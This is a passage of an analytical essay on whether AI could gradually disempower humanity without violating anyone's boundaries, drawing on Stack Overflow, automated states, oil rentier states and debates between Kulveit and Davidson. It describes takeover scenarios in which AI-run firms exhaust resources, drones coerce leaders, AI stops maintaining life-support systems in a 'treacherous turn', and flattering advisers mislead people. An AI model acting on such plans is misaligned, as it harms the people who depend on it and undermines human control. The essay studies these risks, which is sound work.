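Han, Kim and colleagues followed the change for three years in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026). They used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from popular subjects, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from.

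Stack Overflow makes a similar point in reply to reports of its death. The company says developers now report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

However, most of these figures are shares of a shrinking total. The number of advanced questions fell more slowly than the number of easy ones, but it still fell sharply. If the shares Han and colleagues found held across the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and roughly 2,000 a month three years later.

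Experienced users also posted less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that users with 1 to 100 earlier posts reduced their posting by about 22% relative to the comparison sites, while first-time users reduced theirs by only 8%. The experienced users mainly cut back on answering questions, possibly because a smaller audience brings less recognition. But Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall among new users, and nobody has resolved the disagreement.

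### An intact boundary and a vanished niche

Stack Overflow's interior includes its archive, its software and its moderators' rules. Its perceptions are the questions and votes it receives, and its actions are the pages it sends out. AI companies drew away its users without breaking into its servers or deleting its answers. Programmers sent fewer questions, and this change reached the site through its ordinary perceptions, so infiltration was 0 bits. No programmer's boundary was violated either, since each one preferred a faster answer.

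The site lost its niche, the conditions it needed to keep going. It needed people who couldn't get an answer more easily elsewhere, and volunteers who thought others would read what they wrote.

The company that runs the site still has a niche selling software that organizes a firm's internal knowledge. According to its mission statement, 20,000 organizations use the software. Its owner, Prosus, reported 12% revenue growth for two education businesses, mostly thanks to Stack Overflow, according to Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* But Prosus has written off 68% of the price it paid in 2021, as The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* reports. The company survives at a much lower value, while people have almost stopped answering strangers' questions on the public site.

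That practice also helped people who never asked anything. Suppose a public answer takes 20 minutes longer to arrive than a chatbot's but saves 200 later readers a minute each. Waiting would save other people 200 minutes in total, but none of them pay the asker, so she uses the chatbot. Her choice hurts later readers without changing any price or crossing anyone's boundary. If those readers have chatbots too, they may lose little for now, though they will depend on whoever owns the chatbots.

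The change may extend beyond one site. *Coding Alone?* examined GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and found that the link between how much individuals produce and how much they take part in public discussion has weakened.

Most programmers probably don't feel disempowered by this, and in the short run many are better off. But volunteers used to decide what counted as a good answer on Stack Overflow, and any of them could correct a mistake for everybody. A chatbot's users can complain or switch to another company, but they don't run the chatbot.

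### Whether training on the archive was a violation

AI companies may have crossed a line earlier, when they trained their models on the volunteers' answers. Han and colleagues note that the developers of LLaMA, one of the last major models with openly documented training data, used text from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's archive therefore helped create the models that made the site unnecessary.

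Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt an answer if they credit the author and share the adaptation on the same terms. Chatbots rarely name the programmers whose answers they were trained on. People disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation, and whether training requires a licence at all.

The company agreed to a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. That May, Ars Technica reported that some contributors had objected and tried to delete or deface their answers, and that moderators had restored the posts and suspended accounts. The company had consented through its normal decision process, but the people whose work the agreement covered had not been asked.

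Under the informational reading of a boundary, training on public answers is not a violation, because an answer someone has posted is one of her actions and no longer part of her interior. Under the legal reading, it depends on the licence and on copyright law. Even if a court found a violation and ordered companies to retrain their models without the archive, models trained on software manuals and properly licensed code would probably still answer most programming questions, and programmers would still prefer them to waiting for a stranger to reply. Training on the archive may have been wrong and may have sped up the site's decline, but the site could have lost its users anyway.

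### Why governments have needed people

A government could come to need its citizens less while keeping all its powers, and Kulveit and colleagues base their account of states on this possibility. Its citizens, unlike a website's users, couldn't leave it for a chatbot, because people can't easily stop being governed.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which gave people bargaining power. Rulers had to educate people to get a productive workforce, and often had to extend political rights to get willing soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in schooling and the rule of law to promote growth, which helped both countries become democracies within about two generations.

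Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up for work. In democracies, elections are the visible means of control, but governments would also struggle to function if most people didn't voluntarily pay their taxes and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive to their citizens.

AI could end governments' dependence on taxpayers by producing most of the economy's output. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, and protesters demand independent courts, which would deprive its leaders of $10 billion a year in bribes and favours. If the leaders refuse, unrest will stop a fifth of all economic activity that relies on people. Assuming revenue falls in proportion to output, refusing would lose the government $20 billion a year if people produce everything, so the leaders have a financial reason to agree.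 If AI produces most of the output and keeps running through the unrest, refusing would lose less than $10 billion, and that reason disappears.

| Revenue that depends on people | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $18 billion | $10 billion | Concede |
| $60 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | Concede |
| $40 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | Refuse |
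| $20 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | Refuse |

Once revenue that depends on people drops below $50 billion, the other choice becomes cheaper. People still supply half of the government's income at that point, and the constitution has not changed. The example assumes leaders who care only about money, so it leaves out principle, habit and fear of losing an election. But it shows how protest could stop working well before people become economically irrelevant.

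### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Governments have also depended on people to carry out orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

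Even partial automation would weaken this protection. Suppose an unlawful order fails if anyone needed to carry it out refuses, and each person has a 2% chance of refusing. With 100 people involved, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If ten people can do the same job by directing autonomous weapons, the chance is about 82%. Real soldiers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but fewer participants usually means fewer chances for someone to refuse. Better surveillance could also let a government find and stop a protest before it grows.

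Officials can quietly soften or resist bad policies. A benefits clerk may overlook a pointless requirement, and a civil servant may warn a journalist. The same freedom lets officials take bribes or favour their friends. AI systems that stay under control wouldn't build rival centres of power or defy orders out of conviction, which appeals to both honest reformers and autocrats. They also work around the clock, and governments may fear falling behind their rivals if they don't use them.

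Citizens might like the result at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a largely automated state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is, which laws to pass and how to word them. Members of an oversight board might need other AI systems to explain the decisions the board was supposed to check. If AI systems then wrote laws mainly for other AI systems to apply, people could become unable to understand the rules they live under.

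Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, likewise imagines people still voting and passing budgets after AI systems have taken over the real decisions. He estimates that, without countermeasures, this would become irreversible within 15 to 20 years, but the figure comes from his own simulation and isn't evidence about actual governments.

### When the state pays everyone

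A universal income is often proposed to replace lost wages, and it would keep people fed. But governments that depend on taxes need their citizens' cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a universal income could reverse this relationship by leaving citizens dependent on the government's goodwill for their income.

Pensioners show that people can have political influence without being economically useful. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet democratic governments court them because they vote in large numbers.

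But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and who would object if a government stopped paying their parents. They are also protected by human judges, police officers and civil servants who expect pensions themselves. It is unclear whether votes would protect a whole population if nobody in it were needed. The argument is most convincing where a government already wants to stop answering to its voters and lacks only the means, and weaker where leaders, courts and parties still accept that the loser of an election must leave office.

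### What boundary respect would prevent

A government can replace its tax base and its staff without violating anyone's boundary. Companies pay tax on what their AI systems earn, and a ministry that buys software has itself decided to let it in. Citizens learn of the changes from the news or not at all.

Force, by contrast, does cross a boundary. When an AI-controlled police robot drags a protester away, it crosses her bodily boundary without her consent. A strict version of boundary respect would forbid this, removing one way a government could rule against its people's will. It would also forbid the robot from arresting a murderer. Most people would want an exception for lawful arrests, but the government writes the law, so it would also decide which arrests are lawful.

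A government that loses nothing from a demonstration might not need to arrest anybody. It can let the protesters stand in the square for as long as they like. They keep their freedom of speech and none of their boundaries are crossed, even though nobody in power has to respond to them.

### The comparison with oil

Some states already get much of their income from rents such as oil revenue rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on a comparison with these states. They argue that once AI can do people's jobs, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as rulers of many oil states have little reason to build good schools or tax offices.

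Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first, then increasingly senior ones. They emphasize powerful people who no longer need anyone else more than Kulveit and colleagues do, and AI systems running institutions for their own purposes less. In their account, most people could lose out even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

The comparison is useful only if oil makes governments less accountable. Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences, and the pattern wasn't limited to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. They can afford stronger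 security forces. Their economies may also fail to create the educated, specialized workforce that tends to push for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing different countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, and whatever made a country autocratic may also have left it with few industries besides oil. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. In general it did not, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

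Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took control of the industry and began to receive the money, and since then oil does seem to have made transitions to democracy less likely. This matters for AI because it suggests that the effect depends on who gets the revenue, not on how much the country produces.

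The studies moderately support the idea that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but offer much less support for the idea that it destroys established democracies. Norway already had free elections, a competent civil service and a long habit of paying taxes when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It now saves much of the proceeds in a public fund and remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

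Many countries that lead in AI or could tax large AI companies are also old democracies, so Norway may be a better guide for them than Saudi Arabia. But Norway still needs its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and they pay a large share of the state's taxes and staff its army, courts and hospitals. Oil can replace the taxes a state collects from its people, but AI might also replace its soldiers and officials. An automated state could therefore depend on its people less than even the worst oil states ever have.

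In another respect, the comparison with oil may overstate the danger. An oil field can't move abroad, and a state that owns one gets paid directly. AI profits go first to companies, which may shift them to another country or threaten to leave. A government that depends on those companies for revenue would have to listen to them, and it might want voters on its side in any fight over taxes. Citizens could gain from that, or the companies could replace them as the group the government has to keep happy.

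### What governments have handed over so far

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. He said it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on a government website, helping people get official documents.

The appointment transferred much less authority than the title suggests. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Reuters reported that the government gave no details about human oversight. Rama described a gradual transfer of decisions on tenders, but his announcement isn't evidence that an AI system has awarded a contract on its own. Whoever configures the system can still influence its decisions.

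In early 2025, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

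It typically judged each contract on roughly the first 2,500 words. It also made up figures, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before any decision.

Officially, then, people made every decision, but a shortlist influences what they decide because reviewers with little time will mostly look at what is on it. Reviewers who reject 90% of the program's suggestions do control which of the listed contracts survive, but they may never consider cancelling a wasteful one that the program missed. How much of the decision they handed to the program depends on how carefully they checked, and nobody outside the department can tell that from a signature.

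Neither government is close to being able to do without people. Albania's government needs votes, taxes and officials as much as before, and American officials could stop using the program whenever they liked. The Veterans Affairs case shows that a government may rely on AI before the AI is any good at the job, so poor performance won't necessarily keep governments from delegating work to it.

### Whether AI makes institutions weaker or more responsive

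The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey expect serious damage even from AI systems that never take over a state. In their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that courts, universities and the press work because people inside them learn from one another, question decisions and take responsibility, and that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from each other.

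Parts of this argument fit the evidence. Programmers who used to correct each other in public now ask chatbots alone, and the Veterans Affairs program cut short a judgement that needed people who knew what the contracts were for. But calling this a death sentence for institutions goes much further than that evidence. Stack Overflow was unusually exposed because its main product was written answers, which a chatbot could imitate. A court's ruling matters because the law gives the court authority, which a chatbot lacks however good its legal reasoning. Courts and universities have also adapted to printing, telephones and the internet, though none of those could do the thinking for them.

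On the opposite view, AI could help institutions listen to people. If a legislator receives 50,000 comments on a bill and reads 200, an AI system could read the rest and point out an objection that only a few people raised. AI could also help a person who can't afford a lawyer with an appeal. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI can strengthen democracy or concentrate power, depending on how people use it.

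There is some experimental evidence that AI can help people work out what they want together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in the United Kingdom discuss political questions in writing. An AI system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement, the participants criticized it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The study involved more than 5,000 people, but no government had to act on what they agreed, and such agreement is useful only if somebody has a reason to act on it.

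Better service can also hide a loss of influence. Suppose human officials wrongly refuse 5,000 benefit claims a year and correct 60% of these mistakes on appeal, which leaves 2,000 people without money they are owed. An AI system then replaces them and makes only 2,000 mistakes a year, so the government cuts the appeals staff, and appeals now correct just 10% of mistakes. That leaves 1,800 people without their money, slightly fewer than before, so claimants have little reason to complain. If a later version makes 5,000 mistakes a year, 4,500 people will go without, and the officials who used to correct such mistakes will have left.

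## Whether the four changes together would disempower humanity

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and people who lose an election can still strike, sue or move their money. Disempowerment would take losses in several of these areas at once, with nothing left that was strong enough to undo them. The argument that this could happen while AI systems respect every boundary has four premises:

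1. Economic competition, labour displacement, cultural change and institutional substitution can each go very far without a boundary violation.
2. Each of them weakens one of the ways in which people steer society.
3. The losses reinforce one another.
4. Once they have gone far enough, nothing people can still do will reverse them.

### What people would lose

The claim that no boundary is violated is strongest for markets, jobs and government offices. It is less clear for culture, because Critch has no settled account of when it is acceptable to change someone's preferences. Under a strict enough account, much cultural change would be a violation, including much of the influence people have on each other.

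Whether each change weakens people depends on where their influence comes from. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from implicit influence, which people have because economies, cultures and states can't run without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit treats implicit influence as the more important of the two.

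A sceptic might answer that most people already have very little influence over how society is run. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. But those citizens still got roads, schools and a fairly reliable food supply. In the comments on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of the argument, one participant observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, at least while the governments needed them. If elections give citizens less power than people think, then citizens depend more on being needed, and they would lose more if they no longer were.

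*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines someone as in control if she can set goals that are attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. She has to notice what is happening, decide what to do and act, with enough power to deal with obstacles. Control also comes in levels, so a town can lose control of its bus timetable but keep control of its budget. People can also lose control without AI systems gaining it, if AI merely disrupts what they were trying to do.

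Chin and colleagues also summarize a 2024 analysis by the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Boundary respect would prevent much domination but does little to address incapacitation or disenfranchisement.

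### How a loss in one area spreads

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion can bring down a government or a company. A healthy institution might therefore correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that harmful influence can spread through these connections as easily as good influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking.

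Suppose a haulage company replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 drivers with driverless lorries and saves $40,000 a year on each. It spends 1% of the savings, or $3.6 million, on lobbying for looser rules on driverless vehicles. The drivers' union used to collect $500 a year from each driver, $5 million in all. It now collects $500,000, so the company can outspend it seven to one. Looser rules let other companies replace their drivers too, so the next campaign has more money and fewer opponents.

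Kulveit and colleagues describe such links in every direction between the economy, culture and the state. The last column of this table adds examples of how each link could work against people.

| From | To | How influence passes today | How it could reduce people's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Culture | Companies advertise and buy media outlets | AI-run firms pay for stories that make dependence on AI seem normal |
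| Economy | State | Companies lobby and donate to campaigns | Governments loosen rules on replacing people |
| State | Economy | Laws settle who can own property and which contracts count | New laws let AI systems own companies |
| State | Culture | Governments set school curricula and limits on speech | Schools drop skills that AI has made unprofitable |
| Culture | State | Public opinion decides elections | Voters come to trust AI systems more than politicians |
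| Culture | Economy | A stigma makes it hard for an industry to recruit | The stigma against handing decisions to AI fades |

Some of these links already connect AI companies to culture. Companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

Using one institution to repair another can also leave people more exposed. A universal income creates dependence, and a government that shields its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government makes it more vulnerable to whatever is influencing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden.

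### Whether the losses would grow or settle

Davidson asks why the connections between the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep them in good order, since all three start that way. The question is fair, because the effects of feedback can fade as well as grow.

Suppose people have 100 points of influence in each of the three areas, and AI first reduces their influence by 10 points in each. Each point lost in one area then causes a loss of 0.6 points in each of the other two in the next round. The table shows the total loss in each area after each round. It also shows a case in which culture is unaffected and one in which the effect is 0.4 instead of 0.6.

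| Round | Economy and state only, effect 0.6 | All three, effect 0.6 | All three, effect 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| 4 | 22 | 54 | 30 |
| 5 | 23 | 74 | 34 |
| 6 | 24 | 99 | 37 |
| Eventually | 25 | Everything | 50 |

When only the economy and the state affect each other, each new loss is 0.6 times the one before, and the total loss settles at 25. When culture is added, each area takes losses from the other two, so each new loss is 1.2 times the one before, and by the sixth round almost nothing is left. A researcher who studied the areas two at a time would find every pair stable and could miss a collapse of all three.

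But with the weaker effect, people permanently lose half their influence and keep the rest. In this model, the dividing line between partial and total loss is an effect of 0.5. Nobody has measured the real effect, which probably differs from link to link, and the model leaves out people who notice and push back. Tobacco and lobbying are good evidence that losses can spread, but not that they would continue until people have no influence left.

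Besides feedback, Kulveit and colleagues point to incentives that companies, governments and individuals share, such as cheaper work and faster decisions. These incentives push each of them towards AI separately, so people could lose influence in every area even if no area affected the others.

### A production web that nobody planned

Critch, who developed the idea of boundaries from 2022 on, had already described how humanity could lose control through ordinary business. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, including settling disputes among staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

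Largely automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Eventually the group, which Critch calls the "production web", needs nothing from any outside company. Software and robots replace the companies' remaining workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

At first people like the results. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes antitrust cases against the companies hard to bring, because antitrust law looks mainly at whether consumers are better off. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and this leaves regulators with few records to audit. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't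 get past their defences. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand better reports, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each part. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead along the way and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. Correcting or closing a single AI company might likewise change little, since another would do the same work.

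Here is how some steps from the stories, including a much faster version with AI-run organizations, fare under boundary respect:

| Step | Violation? |
|---|---|
| Software replaces managers and staff | No |
| Companies sell people very cheap goods | No |
| Companies stop using banks, and regulators lose their records | No, though it may break reporting laws |
| An AI-run organization gives homeowners cars and houses so that they won't oppose it | No, since they accept the gifts |
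| Armed drones visit national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons | Yes on the legal reading, though the threat adds no infiltration |
| Companies use up farmland and water that they own | No |
| Companies deplete the oxygen in the air | Yes, because thin air harms the body whatever a person perceives |

In these stories, people have mostly lost control before the clearest boundary violation happens. If the AI systems firmly respected boundaries, they wouldn't threaten anyone or ruin the air. People might survive on whatever land and water they still owned, while the companies went on running the economy.

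Critch proposed two other remedies in 2021, both of which he considered arguably necessary. Developers could give AI systems strong preferences against marginalizing people, and societies could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. In 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as the causes of death. Pollution and armed conflict violate boundaries, so the rule could save many lives in such futures.

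### Where a real path would probably break the rule

A path without a single violation is possible in principle, but it is unlikely unless AI systems follow the rule almost perfectly. If 10,000 AI-run companies each had a 0.1% chance of committing a serious violation in a given year, the chance of a year with no serious violations would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

But many violations would make no difference to the outcome. If the haulage company would have got its looser rules without bribing an official, preventing the bribe changes little. Respecting boundaries protects people from disempowerment only if it blocks a step the process needs.

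Fraud is probably unnecessary, because a company with cheaper and better products can win customers honestly. Breaking contracts is more tempting, because a company that owes pensions to thousands of former staff has less reason to pay once those people can no longer hurt it. But it can often buy them out, as Critch's companies do, or wait for its obligations to end.

Expropriation could matter more. If farmers refuse to sell land that AI-run firms want, the firms can't force them to by offering a higher price, and owners who hold out could keep their land for a long time. Firms might then seize the land, which would be a violation on the legal reading, or persuade a government to force a sale by lawful means.

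Repression is the hardest to do without, since sooner or later people may try to use powers they still hold on paper. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, gives the example of the British monarch, who has almost no say in the taxes that officials still collect in his name. A commenter objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. According to another comment, persuasion also played a part, because the French court read Voltaire.

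If that history is a guide, rulers rarely give up power unless somebody forces them to or plainly could. AI systems that respected boundaries couldn't use such force, which would be a real protection. But in the version of the production web with automated banks, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Even if the AI systems didn't resist, switching them off might leave a government's own citizens hungry, and that risk could deter the government as effectively as an army would.

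Respect for boundaries would therefore probably block the violent routes to disempowerment. Humanity could still be disempowered more slowly, if people kept the power to change course but never thought using it was worth the sacrifice.

### When the maintenance stops

In a 2023 online exchange with Lakin, Roman Leventov described an extreme case of this dependence. He imagined that AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have completely lost the ability to run civilization themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, so everyone dies. Leventov said this would count as respecting people's boundaries and yet be an evil "treacherous turn", a term for what happens when an AI system behaves well only until it no longer has to.

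The plan works because of the waiting. Suppose 1,000 engineers know how to run a country's electricity grid without AI, and the grid needs at least 300. AI systems take over, nobody trains new engineers, and 5% of those who remain retire each year. In the 24th year their number falls below 300. Until then the country could cope if the AI systems stopped, but afterwards it would have no power until more people learned the job.

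When the maintenance ends, the pumps stop, the taps run dry, and people see exactly what is happening. Their niche disappears even though infiltration stays at 0 bits.

Lakin replied, rather tentatively, that it would matter whether AI had promised to support people. If Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his future around it. If she then takes it back on terms they never agreed to, she has stolen from him, which is a violation. In the same way, AI would be stealing from people if it had agreed to support them and then stopped.

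American law partly supports this reply, since courts can enforce some promises that people have reasonably relied on, even without a full contract. But the reply stretches the idea of a boundary. Alice is withholding her own future help, which was never inside Bob in the way that his organs or memories are. If his boundary includes everything that others have promised him, it already covers part of his niche, and nobody could locate it without knowing what those promises were.

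Now suppose nobody promised anything. AI-run companies sell power, water and food on 30-day contracts. They deliver everything they have sold, give proper notice and then don't renew. One could argue that they made an implied promise to keep supplying people, because they knew people were giving up the skills to manage without them. A company could rule that out by printing on every bill that the service may end at any time. Most customers would still sign up, since the alternative costs more.

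A rule forbidding this would have to impose a duty the supplier never accepted. Governments sometimes impose such duties. Under the Natural Gas Act, for example, an American company can't abandon an interstate gas service without a regulator's approval. But that kind of duty protects people's circumstances, and respecting boundaries doesn't require protecting those.

The companies also don't need to intend harm, since they might leave a region just because its people can no longer pay. Even AI systems that kept every promise forever would only keep people alive. The country depends on them from the 24th year on, whether or not they ever stop.

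### Whether votes and shares would be enough

Davidson thinks people with formal power would mostly keep it. If human work earned nothing, he argues, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems ever earned much themselves, governments could tax that income at more than 50%. He accepts that most people could lose power in this way, but expects a small elite to keep it. He roughly estimates that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

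Kulveit answers that property and taxes both rely on the state to enforce them, so people would depend more on the state staying on their side. Davidson asks why they would depend on it more than they do now. Somebody replying on Kulveit's behalf points out that a worker who loses her savings can fall back on wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. People's income then wouldn't depend on a yearly decision, though a later government could still repeal the law.

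They also disagree about who controls states and large companies. Kulveit thinks the head of such an institution often serves it more than controls it. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems served the president personally, he argues, the republic would become a dictatorship, and its citizens and institutions would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see their loss of power coming and change the systems' goals. That seems a good objection in the case of a small group with direct access to the systems.

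If 50 officials and executives keep control and eight billion people lose it, nearly everyone is disempowered, even though humanity isn't in the strictest sense. AI systems could bring about that result, too, without crossing any boundary.

Votes are more widely spread than shares. Voters could tax AI-run companies, break them up or nationalize them, as long as the officials or AI systems in charge of enforcement obeyed. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't, so the most powerful economies might end up in the states where people have the least say. They still believe that people can intervene today. The premise that nothing can reverse the losses is therefore a prediction that will come true only if people wait too long.

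### Whether honest advisers would warn people

If AI systems are truthful and highly capable, leaders can ask them whether current policies are heading for disaster. Davidson thinks few enough people run the leading countries and AI companies that they could agree to stop, especially since they deal with each other repeatedly. He also expects people to understand the process better as it unfolds, because it is gradual. In the meantime, leaders could have millions of AI researchers work on making AI systems more trustworthy.

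One reply is that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers even when good ones are available. Davidson raises a similar objection to his own view. Customers may prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies may stop selling truthful ones that make the companies look bad. Eventually even the companies' own staff might have no system that would tell them what was going wrong. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI systems have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and he thinks this truthfulness might well carry over to questions people can't check.

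Honest advisers might also recommend the steps that cause the trouble. If a finance minister asks whether her country should automate its tax office before its neighbours do, the truthful answer may be yes. The adviser could add that all the countries would do better if they agreed to wait. But the countries would have to decide who gives up what, and a participant in the discussion of Davidson's critique points out that there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves everything to their AI systems afterwards.

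Good advice helps people most when they don't know what is coming, and less when they know but want different things. An AI system that respects boundaries might not give even that advice, because it can foresee disempowerment and say nothing without violating anyone's boundary.

### Whether competition would keep serving people

Companies have to please their customers, and Davidson argues that the customers will be human as long as people own most of the wealth. A related objection to the production web is that a fully automated company that pays all its profits to human shareholders can be just as efficient as one that pays them to nobody. Competition rewards companies for how well they make money, regardless of who receives it.

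This is a strong objection to the idea that efficiency alone would squeeze people out. It is weaker for things that nobody pays companies to protect. Suppose two companies start at the same size. The first grows by 10% a year, and the second by 8% because it spends money on keeping a river clean. After 50 years the first company is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 100 years more than six times. Both have served their customers well throughout. A law requiring clean rivers would remove the first company's advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the state still serves the people who drink the water.

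Competition also serves what customers currently want, which culture influences. Kulveit points to anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money, which he thinks influence the opinions of the extremely rich. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture and can therefore control them. But another participant remarks that people already produce clickbait because it pays. The owners of AI companies could end up competing to produce the most effective clickbait.

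### Whether people chose the result

Respecting boundaries is meant to let people decide for themselves, so perhaps it also means accepting what they decide. If people freely bought cheaper translations, confided in AI companions and voted for automated tax offices, one might say they chose the society those decisions produced.

But people can agree to every step without agreeing to the combined effect. For example, a patient who accepts one pill from her heart specialist and another from her dentist, each safe on its own, has not consented to a combination that stops her heart.

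People can also foresee the combined effect and bring it about anyway. Suppose 100 countries are each deciding whether to hand their administration to AI systems. A country that does so gains 3 points from lower costs. But its decision also makes AI a little harder for people everywhere to keep under control, and every country, including that one, loses 0.1 points as a result.

| Other countries that automate | Result for a country that doesn't | Result for a country that does |
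|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | −5.0 | −2.1 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −7.0 |

A country is 2.9 points better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all of them automate, and each ends up with −7 when it could have had 0. Nobody has lied, miscalculated or violated a boundary. No government has a reason to stop alone, but every government would sign an enforceable treaty that stopped all of them.

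The result depends on how large the shared harm is. If each decision to automate took only 0.01 points from every country, all of them would finish with 2 points, and they would be right to go ahead. The countries would freely choose automation in both cases, so we can't infer from their choice whether the harm is large or small.

Davidson thinks that handing over control could turn out well. He says that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that if AI systems really are aligned, it might be a grave mistake not to let them take charge. A public that understood the handover and voted for it wouldn't be disempowered as long as it could take control back.

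A public that also gave up the power to reverse its decision would have chosen its own disempowerment. Mill rejected a similar choice, arguing that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his decisions. Even if Mill was wrong about that, people can make such a choice only for themselves. Their grandchildren would live with the result without having agreed to any of the steps.

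## What a low-impact agent would refuse to do

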